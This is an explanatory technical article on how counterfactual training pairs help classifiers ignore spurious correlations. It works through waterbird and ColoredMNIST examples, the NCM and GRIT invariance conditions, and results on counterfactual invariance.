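# Properties that counterfactual training pairs need for robustness to spurious correlations

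## Spurious correlations and counterfactual pairs

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but can weaken or reverse in deployment. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one example that differ only because of a chosen intervention, such as changing the background behind a bird from water to land. These pairs are relevant to spurious correlations because they isolate variation that predictions should ignore, which ordinary labelled data rarely does.

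The usual illustration of a spurious correlation is a thought experiment about cows and camels, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses as motivation. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal. It will then fail on a cow standing on a beach.

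Real datasets also contain spurious correlations. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Text datasets have spurious correlations too. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, crowdworkers often used negation words like "never" when writing contradictions. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model that learns to associate these words with contradiction does badly on contradictions without them.

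### Why average loss favours the wrong feature

An environment, also called a domain, is a setting with its own data distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. A distribution shift is a change in that distribution, most importantly between training and deployment. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine that cows stand in pasture in 80% of one environment's photographs and 90% of another's. This variation is a clue that the link between cows and grass is spurious. A cow's outline is a stable feature, meaning that its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. Practitioners usually pool the data from all their sources and shuffle them before training, which removes the clue.

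Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on the pooled data chooses the model parameters θ that minimise the average training loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ). The trained model uses any feature that lowers this average, even if the feature won't predict the label in other data. Average accuracy on a test set from the same distribution cannot reveal reliance on such features, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy. They group the data by label and spurious feature (e.g. waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land) and report the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. One ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on bird pictures had an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

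For example, suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which are equally common, using two features: the bird's shape s and the background b. Each feature is +1 when it points to a waterbird and −1 when it points to a landbird. Shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in both training and deployment, because some birds are partly hidden. Background agrees 95% of the time in training and 5% in deployment. Given the label, the two features are independent.

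A linear model computes the score w_s·s + w_b·b and predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a model of exactly this form. With unlimited data and the logistic loss, the standard loss for two-class problems, ERM gives each feature a weight equal to the log-odds that the feature is right:

w_s = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

w_b = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

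The background carries more than twice the weight of the shape, so it decides every case in which the two conflict.

| Shape | Background | Share of cases in training | Share of cases in deployment | ERM prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with label | agrees with label | 76% | 4% | correct |
| agrees with label | disagrees | 4% | 76% | wrong |
| disagrees | agrees with label | 19% | 1% | correct |
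| disagrees | disagrees | 1% | 19% | wrong |

ERM's accuracy is therefore 95% in training and 5% in deployment, while a model that used shape alone would score 80% in both. Worst-group accuracy reveals the problem before deployment. Even in training, the ERM model misclassifies every waterbird over land, while the shape model classifies 80% of them correctly. By average training loss, though, the ERM model is better, at 0.16 against 0.50 for the shape model. In deployment its loss rises to 2.16, far worse than the 0.69 from giving every bird even odds.

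A model can rely on the background even when the background isn't the better predictor of the label. Alavi also considers the case where shape and background both match the label in every training example. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that fits most models, then converges to weights proportional to each feature's size, so a large, vivid background still influences predictions even though shape alone would be enough.

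### How one pair removes the background

Now take a single waterbird and show it against water, (s, b) = (+1, +1), and against land, (+1, −1). The difference between the two is δ = (0, 2). If the model must give both pictures the same score, its weights have to satisfy

0·w_s + 2·w_b = 0,

and so w_b = 0. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, a paper on learning from imperfect pairs, write the general form of this condition for a linear model as θ·δ = 0, one equation per pair. Fitting the remaining weight under the constraint gives w_s = ln 4 as before, and accuracy is 80% whatever the background does.

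The constraint lowers training accuracy by 15 points, which is worthwhile only when the correlation between background and label might change. The shape model is also not the best possible model for this deployment, because someone who knew that the correlation would reverse could predict the opposite of what each background indicated in training and score 95%. The shape model is the sensible choice for someone who does not know how the correlation will change.

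The equation contains no label, so a pair can be useful even if nobody has said what kind of bird it shows. The equation is effective because it constrains the difference within the pair. Adding the same two pictures to thousands of others as ordinary training examples would barely change w_b.

If every training picture is edited to have a random background, the background agrees with the label half the time and its weight becomes ln 1 = 0. If only half the pictures are edited, agreement falls to 72.5% and the weight to about 0.97. That is below the weight on shape, so the model now follows shape when the two conflict, but the background still has some influence. Alavi notes that, in general, training on a mix of edited and unedited data shrinks the weight on a spurious feature without removing it.

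### What makes a pair counterfactual

Structural causal models give the phrase "everything else held fixed" an exact meaning. A model consists of variables, a mechanism for each variable (a rule that computes it from its causes) and noise, which represents all unrecorded influences on the outcome. An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged.

In the bird example, the variables are the label, the shape, the background and the photograph. The mechanism for the background might draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and match the background to the label if U is below 0.95. In deployment, the threshold is 0.05 and every other mechanism stays the same. The photograph depends on the shape, the background and noise such as the bird's pose, the light and sensor grain.

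Running both models on the same noise produces a counterfactual pair. With U = 0.5, the training model places a waterbird on water and the deployment model places it on land, in the same pose and light. The backgrounds differ in this way for 90% of draws of U. In the other 10%, U is below 0.05 or above 0.95, and both models produce the same background. The two pictures are then identical, so the pair gives no information about what to ignore.

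A counterfactual differs from a plain intervention in that it reuses the noise. A photographer who takes all the pictures on land has intervened on the background, but the pictures are of different birds on a different day. They can show how predictions change across a population, but not how the prediction for a particular bird would have changed.

Nobody observes an exact counterfactual pair, because each event happens only once. If a gull was photographed over water, no one can retake that same photograph with a forest behind the bird. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X(z) and X(z′) for the two versions of an input under two settings of the irrelevant factor, and stress that such data are never observed. People can collect only approximations. Bai and colleagues mention cars of one model photographed from different angles,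 and similar tissue samples from one patient under different microscopes. Pair noise is any difference between a pair's members other than the intended change.

### Pairs that keep the label and pairs that flip it

Pictures of the same gull over water and over a forest form an invariant pair. They differ only in features that should not matter, so they should get the same prediction. Replacing the gull in the forest picture with a sparrow changes the correct label from waterbird to landbird. The original and edited forest pictures form a label-flipping pair, in which a minimal edit changes the correct label.

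In the two-feature model, the difference between the gull and the sparrow is δ = (2, 0). If we mistook them for an invariant pair and required equal scores, we would set w_s to zero and the model could use only the background. A label-flipping pair needs the opposite treatment because its two members need different predictions, and it is useless without its labels.

Veitch and colleagues give the example of changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review, which should not change the predicted sentiment. They also give the example of changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" when the task is to predict how many readers will vote a review helpful, and the analyst wants that prediction to stay the same. The same edit would flip the label if the task were predicting sentiment. Whether a pair is label-flipping or invariant therefore depends on the task as well as the edit.

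### Three benchmarks

Most of the measured results on the subject come from a few artificial datasets, and three of them recur.

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, whereas the test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds.

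Arjovsky and colleagues built ColoredMNIST from handwritten digits. They labelled each digit by whether it is below five, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and coloured each digit red or green. Colour disagrees with the final label 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% at test. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit's shape does during training, but predicts it poorly at test.

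Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, onto an urban or rural scene. The task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and the second object each match the label in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both fail to match it in only 0.25% of them.

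The builders of these datasets control the parts of each example, so they can swap one part and come close to an exact counterfactual. This is rarely possible with data from a hospital or a street camera. Bai and colleagues made 240 Waterbirds pairs by placing each bird on the opposite kind of background, but the match is not perfect. One image in each pair is a JPEG and the other a PNG, so the bird's pixels can differ slightly.

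### What to ask of a set of pairs

The members of a pair should not differ in anything that carries stable information about the label, because the equation θ·δ = 0 removes whatever differs between them, useful or not. Whether a pair meets this requirement depends partly on what the model is for. Real waterbirds spend their time near water, so an app that identifies birds for visitors to a single lake might reasonably use the scenery. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the analyst to judge which dependencies count as spurious in each application.

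The pairs need to cover enough of the ways that spurious features can vary. One pair sufficed for the bird because the background occupied a single coordinate. The image encoder that Bai and colleagues use describes each picture by 512 numbers. Changing a lake to a forest may change many of these numbers, and changing an ocean to bamboo may shift them in a different direction. Each pair removes at most one direction. In UrbanCars, if the pairs vary only the background, a model can still rely on the cow, however many pairs there are.

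Small errors in the pairs can make the constraint remove the useful feature too. Suppose the gull turns its head between the two pictures, which shifts the shape feature slightly and makes the difference δ = (0.2, 2). The constraint now gives w_b = −w_s/10, so the background gets a small weight instead of none. If we add a second pair with an error in the opposite direction, δ = (−0.1, 2), the only weights that satisfy both equations exactly are w_s = 0 and w_b = 0, and the model ignores the bird as well as the background.

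## Which differences a pair may contain

A pair is valid when its members differ only in ways that do not affect the correct prediction. Making this precise requires an assumption about what can change between environments. Bai and colleagues state this assumption in terms of causes in the 2025 version of their paper, where they call their method Noisy Counterfactual Matching (NCM), and in terms of probabilities in the October 2026 version, where they present Geometric Robustness Invariant Training (GRIT).

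### The non-ancestor condition

In a structural causal model, an ancestor of the label is any variable that influences the label, directly or through other variables. NCM treats each environment as a structural causal model and assumes that the mechanisms of the label and its ancestors are the same in every environment. The mechanisms of all other variables may differ.

Suppose an ornithologist labels each bird by its shape, and a designer then picks a background to suit the label. Shape is an ancestor of the label and background is a descendant, so environments may differ in how the designer picks backgrounds but not in which birds turn up or how the ornithologist labels them. Environments may also differ in variables that only share a cause with the label. For example, the season might affect both which birds are present and how bright the light is. The light's mechanism may vary because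 the light is not an ancestor of the label, but the season is an ancestor, so its mechanism must stay the same.

Under the non-ancestor condition, both members of a counterfactual pair have the same label and the same ancestors of the label, because they share noise. Only variables whose mechanisms differ, and variables downstream of those, can change. A descendant of the label can therefore remain useful. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray is a descendant of pneumonia, which causes it. If pneumonia clouds the lung in the same way at every hospital, the patch appears in both members of the pair, and matching the model's predictions on them does not stop it from using the patch.

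Proposition 1 of the NCM version concerns the optimally robust classifier, which has the lowest possible loss in its worst environment:

h* = argmin_h max_e E_e[ℓ(h(x), y)].

The proposition states that h* gives equal predictions to the two members of any such counterfactual pair.

### How the proof works

Let z₁ be the variables that stay the same across environments, z₂ the variables that environments can change, and u the remaining noise in the picture. The picture is a function of all three, so the classifier's prediction is also a function of them, k(u, z₁, z₂). For fixed u and z₁, let φ(α) be the expected loss from predicting α. The proof assumes that φ is strictly convex, so there is a single best prediction, c.

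A lemma first moves the maximum over environments inside the average over u and z₁, so the worst environment can be found separately for each combination of u and z₁. That environment puts all its probability on whichever value of z₂ gives the highest loss. If the classifier predicts anything other than c for some value of z₂, the loss at that value is above φ(c), and so is the worst-case loss. The worst-case loss is therefore lowest when the classifier predicts c for every value of z₂. The members of a pair differ only in z₂, so they get the same prediction.

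In the two-feature bird example, a bird shaped like a waterbird is a waterbird 80% of the time. Predicting 80% for these birds gives an expected loss of 0.50. A classifier that predicts 95% when such a bird is over water has an expected loss of 0.64 in an environment where all of these birds are over water.

The argument requires, as Bai and colleagues state in the appendix, that environments can "concentrate probability mass" on any value of z₂. It also requires that the picture reveal u and z₁, since otherwise the classifier couldn't choose a separate prediction for each combination. A picture taken in complete darkness would not reveal them.

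### A class of only two environments

Suppose the only possible environments are the two training environments of ColoredMNIST, where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both. Colour is chosen after the label, so it is not an ancestor of the label, and the non-ancestor condition holds.

The best classifier for the 80% environment, under logistic loss, has weights

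w_shape = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

w_colour = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

This classifier has the lowest possible loss in the 80% environment, and its loss in the 90% environment is even lower. It is therefore the optimally robust classifier for the two environments, and it relies on colour more than on shape.

| Colour agrees with label | Loss using shape and colour | Accuracy using shape and colour | Loss using shape alone | Accuracy using shape alone |
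|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 0.31 | 90% | 0.56 | 75% |
| 80% (training) | 0.42 | 80% | 0.56 | 75% |
| 10% (test) | 1.17 | 10% | 0.56 | 75% |

This contradicts the conclusion of Proposition 1. Suppose a digit's shape matches its label, and its colour matches the label in the 90% environment but not in the 80% environment. The optimally robust classifier gives the correct label a probability of 92% when the colour matches and 43% when it does not. The proposition fails because neither environment can give every digit the same colour, so the proof's first requirement does not hold.

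Two environments can be enough for the optimally robust classifier to use shape alone. If every digit were red in one environment and green in the other, colour would carry no information about the label in either.

The proof's requirement is also stronger than necessary. Suppose we add the test environment, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. In an equal mixture of the 90% and 10% environments, colour agrees half the time and is useless, so shape alone gives the lowest loss on the mixture. A classifier's worst-case loss is at least its loss on the mixture, and the shape classifier has the same loss in every environment, so it is now optimally robust. Its optimality depends on whether some mixture of the possible environments makes colour uninformative once the shape is known.

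*When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) gives a related sufficient condition called controllability. For every environment in the class, the class must also contain a modified version in which the stable features are as informative about the label as the full input. The paper's example is a dog photographed on grass. A photographer could reproduce the wind and light in a studio and photograph the same dog in front of a green screen, where the background gives no information about the animal. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) similarly bases its worst-case argument for ignoring spurious features on settings where the distribution of those features given the label can change greatly.

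Anyone who uses colour-swapped pairs with these two training environments therefore assumes that deployment may differ from both by much more than they differ from each other, which the training data cannot confirm.

### From causes to stable predictions

GRIT replaces the causal condition with a statistical one. It starts from a feature vector z, the list of numbers that a fixed encoder computes from each input. It assumes that there is a subspace S of the feature space, meaning a set of directions and their combinations, for which

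P_e(y | z_S) = P_inv(y | z_S) in every environment e,

where z_S is the part of z that lies in S. In words, the label distribution given the stable features is the same everywhere. The directions at right angles to S make up the spurious subspace, along which variation should not affect the prediction. Bai and colleagues call it the unstable subspace. The difference between the members of a valid pair lies entirely within it.

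This assumption adapts one from *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015), which assumes that the distribution of the target given some subset of the input variables is the same in all training tasks and in the test task. For linear regression, the paper proves that a predictor using only that subset has the lowest worst-case squared error over all test distributions that preserve this relationship, subject to a technical condition. These distributions include ones in which the other variables are useless, so the problem with the two ColoredMNIST environments does not arise. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that nobody can test the assumption about the test task on training data, and they doubt that any nontrivial guarantee for an unseen task is possible without an assumption of this kind.

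GRIT's assumption allows some changes that NCM's does not. NCM's non-ancestor condition requires the joint distribution of the label and its ancestors to stay fixed, while GRIT requires this only of the distribution of the label given the stable features. For example, under GRIT's assumption a new site could have many more young birds, as long as a bird of a given appearance is just as likely to be a waterbird as before.

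However, the relationship between the observed features and the label can change even when the causal mechanism is fixed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that the best predictor can change between environments when relevant causes of the label are unobserved. Suppose the ornithologist uses both shape and birdsong, but the photographs record only shape. If the songs differ between sites, the probability of "waterbird" given shape can change even though the ornithologist's rule stays the same.

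A change in how common each label is can also break the assumption. Suppose that species determines shape, and shape indicates the right type for 80% of birds of each type. If half the birds at the training site are waterbirds, then 80% of the birds shaped like waterbirds are waterbirds. At a new site where only 10% of birds are waterbirds, that figure falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 31%. Swapping backgrounds would still produce valid differences, but the trained model's probabilities would be wrong at the new site.

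Even when the assumption holds, the best linear predictor may vary. Bai and colleagues give an example in which a feature Z takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, distributed symmetrically around zero. The target is always Z³, but the slope of the best linear fit depends on how often each value occurs. The slope is about 1.92 when Z is ±2 in 10% of cases, and about 3.92 when Z is ±2 in 90% of cases.

### A construction that gives valid pairs

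Bai and colleagues describe one way for data to satisfy the GRIT assumption. Suppose the features have the form

Z = AC + BV.

Here C is the task content, such as the bird's shape, and V is everything else in the features. The matrices A and B map C and V into orthogonal subspaces that together span the feature space. The label distribution given C is the same in every environment, but V's relationship to C and the label may change between environments.

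If two observations share the same C, the term AC cancels in their difference:

Z − Z′ = B(V − V′).

The difference therefore lies in the spurious subspace. Suppose A = (0.6, 0.8) and B = (−0.8, 0.6), with C for shape and V for background. A waterbird over water, with C = 1 and V = 1, has features A + B = (−0.2, 1.4). The same bird over land, with V = −1, has features A − B = (1.4, 0.2). Each coordinate mixes shape and background, but the difference between the two pictures is (−1.6, 1.2) = 2B, so we can find the direction to ignore without interpreting the coordinates. If z₁ and z₂ here denote the two coordinates, the remaining direction, A, gives 0.6·z₁ + 0.8·z₂ = 1 for both pictures.

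A set of pairs has full coverage when its differences span the whole spurious subspace. This happens exactly when the differences V − V′ span every direction in which V can vary.

Training environments alone may not be enough to find the stable subspace. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that a test for invariance identifies the stable subspace only if no other subspace of the same dimension also passes. For example, if the background agrees with the label 95% of the time in both training environments, it passes the test just as the shape does. A background-swapped pair would distinguish the two, because whoever made it already knew that the background should not matter.

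GRIT's assumption also doesn't guarantee that S contains everything useful. If each label has the same frequency in every environment, a subspace with no directions satisfies the assumption, but a model restricted to it could predict only the overall frequency of each label.

### Why the pairs do not reveal the causal graph

Two causal graphs can produce the same data and the same pairs. In the first, the ornithologist's label depends on shape, and the background depends on the label (shape → label → background). In the second, the label is the bird's true type, which influences both its shape and its background (shape ← label → background). In this example, both types are equally common, shape agrees with the label 80% of the time, and how often the background agrees with the label varies by environment.

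Both graphs give the same probability to every combination of shape, label and background in every environment. In both, the label distribution given shape is stable, and changing the background does not change the shape or label. Neither the stability nor the agreement within pairs can therefore show which graph is right.

The graphs do differ in what would happen if someone changed the shape. In the first graph, this could change the label. In the second, shape is not an ancestor of the label, so changing it could not change the label, and NCM would allow shape's mechanism to vary between environments. Deciding whether to worry about such a change requires knowledge from outside the data. Bai and colleagues therefore treat GRIT's assumption as a statistical condition on the chosen features and make no causal claim.

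### Hard cases

One example from Bai and colleagues is a patient X-rayed on two machines. If the scans are an hour apart, the lungs are practically the same and only the machine's effects on the image differ, so this is a valid pair for diagnosing pneumonia. The pair is still valid if staff use a portable machine for the sickest patients, since the resulting link between machine and diagnosis is the kind of correlation the pair should remove.

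The pair stops being valid if one machine's image is too blurry to show a small patch of infection. Requiring equal predictions would then discourage the model from using the patch in sharp images. The non-ancestor condition still allows this pair, because the machine does not affect whether the patient is ill. However, the proof of Proposition 1 requires the image to reveal z₁, and the blurry image no longer does. GRIT's condition excludes the pair if the patch is part of the stable features, because the difference between the scans then extends outside the spurious subspace.

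Scans of one patient before and after treatment can form a valid invariant pair for some tasks but not others. If the task is to detect pneumonia and antibiotics have cured it, the correct label has changed, so the pair is invalid. If the antibiotics have only partly worked, both scans have the label "pneumonia", but the pair is still invalid because the second scan contains weaker evidence of it. If the task were to detect a heart defect that the patient was born with, the same scans could be a valid pair, as long as the treatment did not alter how the heart appears.

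A treatment may also act on a symptom without affecting the disease, as when a doctor drains fluid that pneumonia has caused around the lung. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026), a framework for evaluating image models' robustness to irrelevant variables, uses a training penalty under which changing a cause should change the predicted effect, but changing an effect should not change the predicted cause. Scans before and after draining should therefore get the same pneumonia prediction. This teaches the model to ignore the fluid, which is sensible if hospitals differ in how often they drain it before scanning. If no hospital drains it before scanning, the model loses useful evidence with no benefit.

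An edit can also change more than its maker intended. Suppose someone replaces the water behind a gull with tall grass, and the grass hides its webbed feet. Add a feature f to the bird model, equal to +1 for visible webbed feet, −1 for visible unwebbed feet and 0 for hidden feet. In the order (s, f, b), the difference between the water and grass pictures is (0, 1, 2), and equal scores require

w_f + 2·w_b = 0.

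The model can use the feet only if it also gives the background a weight of the opposite sign and half the size. For a landbird with unwebbed feet, the same edit gives (0, −1, 2). Both equations hold exactly only if w_f and w_b are zero, as in the earlier example of the gull that turned its head. Adding more pairs with the same fault would not let the model use the feet. The editor should keep the feet visible in both pictures or hide them in both.

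Habitat is difficult because it can be real evidence about species. A bird's species influences where it lives, so when the label is the species, habitat is a descendant of the label, and the non-ancestor condition permits a pair that changes it. That does not settle whether the model should ignore habitat. Koyama and Yamaguchi point out that if every environment shows animals in their natural habitats, the background always adds information beyond the animal's appearance, so ignoring it is not optimal. In the two-feature bird model, if the background agreed with the label at least 90% of the time at every possible site, a classifier could score at least 90% everywhere by using the background, compared with 80% by using shape alone.

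The choice also depends on whether the aim is good worst-case or average performance. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a regression model in which the link between a spurious variable and the target varies randomly in strength between tasks. If the link is zero on average, ignoring the variable gives a lower average error on unseen tasks than pooling all the data and using every variable. If the average link is not zero, ignoring the variable is better only when the link varies enough. Habitat belongs to the second case because waterbirds do favour water. There is therefore much more reason to ignore habitat in a model that must also work on zoo photographs than in an app for a single lake.

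### Why sharing a label is not enough

Two examples with the same label shouldn't always get the same prediction, because a label records only the outcome, and the evidence for that outcome can differ greatly between examples. One X-ray might indicate a 95% chance of pneumonia and another a 55% chance, even though both patients turn out to have it.

In the bird model, some birds are partly hidden, which makes their shape misleading. A pair could contain a waterbird in full view and a partly hidden waterbird whose shape looks like a landbird's, both over water. The two have the same label, but they differ by (2, 0), as the gull and the sparrow do, so treating them as an invariant pair would again remove shape.

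Same-label pairs chosen at random differ in the useful feature more often than in the spurious one. Two random waterbirds from the training data differ in shape 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, but in background only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time. The stronger the spurious correlation, the less the background varies among examples with the same label, so training on these pairs mostly teaches the model to ignore the useful feature. Bai and colleagues note that the training method SelfReg penalizes differences between the outputs for randomly paired examples of the same class, which need not show the same object.

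For an edit T and an encoder φ, their condition for an exactly valid pair is

P_S φ(T(x)) = P_S φ(x),

where P_S keeps only the part of the features that lies in S. The edit must leave all the stable features unchanged, which is a stronger requirement than leaving the label unchanged.

Under GRIT's assumption, a pair's recorded labels do not have to match. For example, two radiologists might give different diagnoses for two equally clear scans of the same lungs. If the scans share the same C, the probability of each diagnosis is the same for both, and so is the right prediction. NCM's counterfactuals always share a label, because the label's ancestors, mechanism and noise are the same in both members.

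## What ignoring those differences guarantees

Even if a model gives equal predictions to the two members of every valid pair, including pairs that nobody has made, its performance in deployment still depends on what else changes there. Veitch and colleagues prove when the best such model stays the best, and Bai and colleagues bound how much its loss can rise.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a factor Z if

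f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all settings z and z′,

except in cases of probability zero. Z might be the background of a photograph or the genre of a reviewed film (it is unrelated to GRIT's feature vector z). An invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that Z does not affect. Call this part X⊥. In a picture made by pasting a bird onto a background, X⊥ is the bird.

The definition concerns predictions rather than true labels. Its implications for the data depend on whether the input causes the label or the reverse. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. A film reviewer's opinion, recorded as a star rating, shapes the text of the review, so the label causes the input. In the film example, Z is the genre, and changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" should not change the predicted rating.

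In both structures, Z can be associated with the label without either affecting the other. Confounding means that an unobserved common cause influences both. For example, book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and readers may vote book reviews helpful more often. Selection means that an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both Z and the label. If most romantic comedies get at least 100 reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict rating in a dataset limited to films with that many reviews. Veitch and colleagues call an association purely spurious if the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond what X⊥ and Z provide.

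They prove that an invariant predictor must satisfy an independence condition, which differs between the cases:

| Causal structure | Source of the association | Implied independence |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | confounding, selection or both | prediction is independent of Z among examples with the same label |
| Input causes label | confounding only | prediction is independent of Z overall |
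| Input causes label | selection only, and the association is purely spurious | prediction is independent of Z among examples with the same label |

Choosing the wrong condition can rule out a classifier that ignores the background. In the two-feature bird model, suppose the bird's type causes both its shape and its background. A classifier that uses shape alone correctly labels 80% of waterbirds over either background, so it satisfies the condition for that structure. But it violates overall independence, because it labels 77% of the training pictures over water "waterbird" and only 23% of those over land.

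A model that satisfied overall independence would have to predict "waterbird" equally often over both backgrounds, although 95% of the birds over water are waterbirds and only 5% of those over land are. Even a model that recognised every bird perfectly could then be right in at most 55% of cases. For example, if it predicted "waterbird" for half the pictures over water, all of those predictions could be right, but its "landbird" predictions for the other half could add at most 5% of the pictures over water, because only 5% show landbirds.

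In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) describe the same conflict for methods that compare environments. They observe that a model can satisfy the right condition and still be useful, but must discard predictive information to satisfy a wrong one. Their method uses this difference to choose among three candidate structures during training.

Veitch and colleagues tested the two conditions on Amazon clothing reviews, where the label is the reviewer's score and so causes the text. They added a marker to common words such as "the" so that the word's form was an irrelevant factor associated with the score. They then trained models with a penalty on the distance between the distributions of predictions for the two forms. When they applied the penalty within each label, as the causal structure requires, swapping the markers changed as few as 1.4% of predicted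 labels. When they applied it overall, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and strong penalties greatly reduced accuracy on the original data. In a second experiment on reviews where the label causes the text, models trained with the overall penalty were more sensitive to swapped adjectives than models trained without a penalty.

### When the best invariant predictor stays the best

The transfer theorem of Veitch and colleagues covers deployment distributions that are causally compatible with the training distribution. Causally compatible distributions have the same causal graph and label frequencies, and differ only in the distribution of the confounder, the selection rule or both.

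Let f* be the predictor with the lowest training loss among all counterfactually invariant predictors, where the loss is squared error or cross-entropy (the logistic loss when there are two classes). The theorem states that f* also has the lowest deployment loss among invariant predictors if any one of these conditions holds:

- The label causes the input.
- The input causes the label, there is no confounding (though there may be selection), and the association is purely spurious.
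- The input causes the label, there is no selection (though there may be confounding), the association is purely spurious, and X⊥ and the confounder U have additive effects on the label: Y = g(X⊥) + g̃(U) + ξ, where the noise ξ averages zero for every value of X⊥.

Under either loss, the best invariant prediction is the average label given X⊥, so the proof only has to show that this average is the same in training and deployment. When the label causes the input, neither the confounder nor the selection rule affects X⊥ among examples with the same label, so P(X⊥ | Y) stays fixed. The label frequencies are also fixed, so P(Y | X⊥) stays the same by Bayes' rule. The joint distribution of X⊥ and Y also stays the same, so every invariant predictor has the same loss in deployment as in training.

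The additivity condition rules out cases where the confounder changes how X⊥ relates to the label. Suppose readers find 80% of clothing reviews with measurements helpful and 40% of those without, while for books the figures are reversed. Half the reviews of each product type include measurements. On a site where 90% of reviews are about clothes, 76% of reviews with measurements are helpful, against 44% of the others. On a site where 90% are about books, these two figures swap. The label frequencies match, since 60% of reviews are helpful on both sites, but a model that learned on the clothing site to favour measurements would do badly on the book site.

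The theorem compares f* only with other invariant predictors, and a predictor that uses Z's effects can beat all of them everywhere. Veitch and colleagues prove this with an input that equals 1 only when the label and Z both equal 1. Visible webbed feet would behave like this if water always hid a bird's feet and the only evidence in a picture was whether webbed feet were visible. Moving a waterbird from land to water would hide its feet, so an invariant predictor could not use them and would have to give every picture the same prediction. If half the birds are waterbirds, that prediction is right 50% of the time. A rule that predicts "waterbird" when webbed feet are visible and "landbird" otherwise is right for every landbird and every waterbird on land, so it is always at least as accurate as the invariant predictor and usually more accurate.

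Invariance gives the lowest worst-case loss over all causally compatible distributions if two further requirements hold. The parts of the input that depend on both Z and the label must add no information about the label beyond what X⊥ and Z provide, and every value of Z that occurs with one label must also occur with another. The second requirement matters because the proof constructs a bad deployment distribution by selection. Selection can only discard examples, so it could not produce a dataset of waterbirds on land from a population that had none.

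### What matching distributions cannot establish

Anyone who has recorded Z can check the independence conditions without counterfactual data. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that counterfactual invariance implies conditions like these, but that satisfying them implies nothing about how often a change in Z would change the prediction.

Their central example has two binary variables, which here can be a picture's background and a model's prediction. Suppose each bird is equally likely to appear over water or land, and that the model says "waterbird" for half the pictures over each. Each bird belongs to one of four types, according to what the model would predict over each background. Here are two populations that fit those facts:

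| Prediction over water | Prediction over land | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird | waterbird | 50% | 0% |
| landbird | landbird | 50% | 0% |
| waterbird | landbird | 0% | 50% |
| landbird | waterbird | 0% | 50% |

Changing the background never changes the prediction in population A and always changes it in population B. Population B would arise if half the birds faced each way and the model predicted "waterbird" only for left-facing birds over water and right-facing birds over land. In mixtures of the two populations, the share of predictions that change can take any value in between. Ordinary data show each bird over only one background, so no number of pictures can distinguish these cases.

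The frequencies of the predictions can limit how many birds get different predictions over the two backgrounds, although independence alone cannot. If the model called 80% of birds "waterbird" over each background, at least 60% of birds would have to get the same prediction over both.

Fawkes and Evans also show that, among causal models with discrete variables that satisfy the independence conditions, those with exact invariance have measure zero, just as a line has zero area within a square. For almost all such models, the only invariant functions are those that use no descendant of Z, so if every input variable is a descendant of Z, only constant predictions are invariant. Pictures made by pasting are an exception, because the bird's pixels do not depend on the background even though the picture as a whole does. In a real photograph, light reflected from the water may fall on the bird,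 so exact invariance may be an unrealistic requirement.

Pairs supply the missing information directly. If a hundred birds were each shown over both backgrounds, all hundred predictions would stay the same in population A, and none would in population B. Distribution matching can still reduce sensitivity in practice, as it did in the clothing reviews, but Veitch and colleagues could measure the 1.4% only because they had made swapped versions of the reviews.

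### Predictive words and words that matter

Whether a feature predicts the label is a different question from whether changing the feature should change the prediction. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates the two questions using a small model of restaurant reviews. The paper responds to a proposal that all correlations between single words and labels are spurious.

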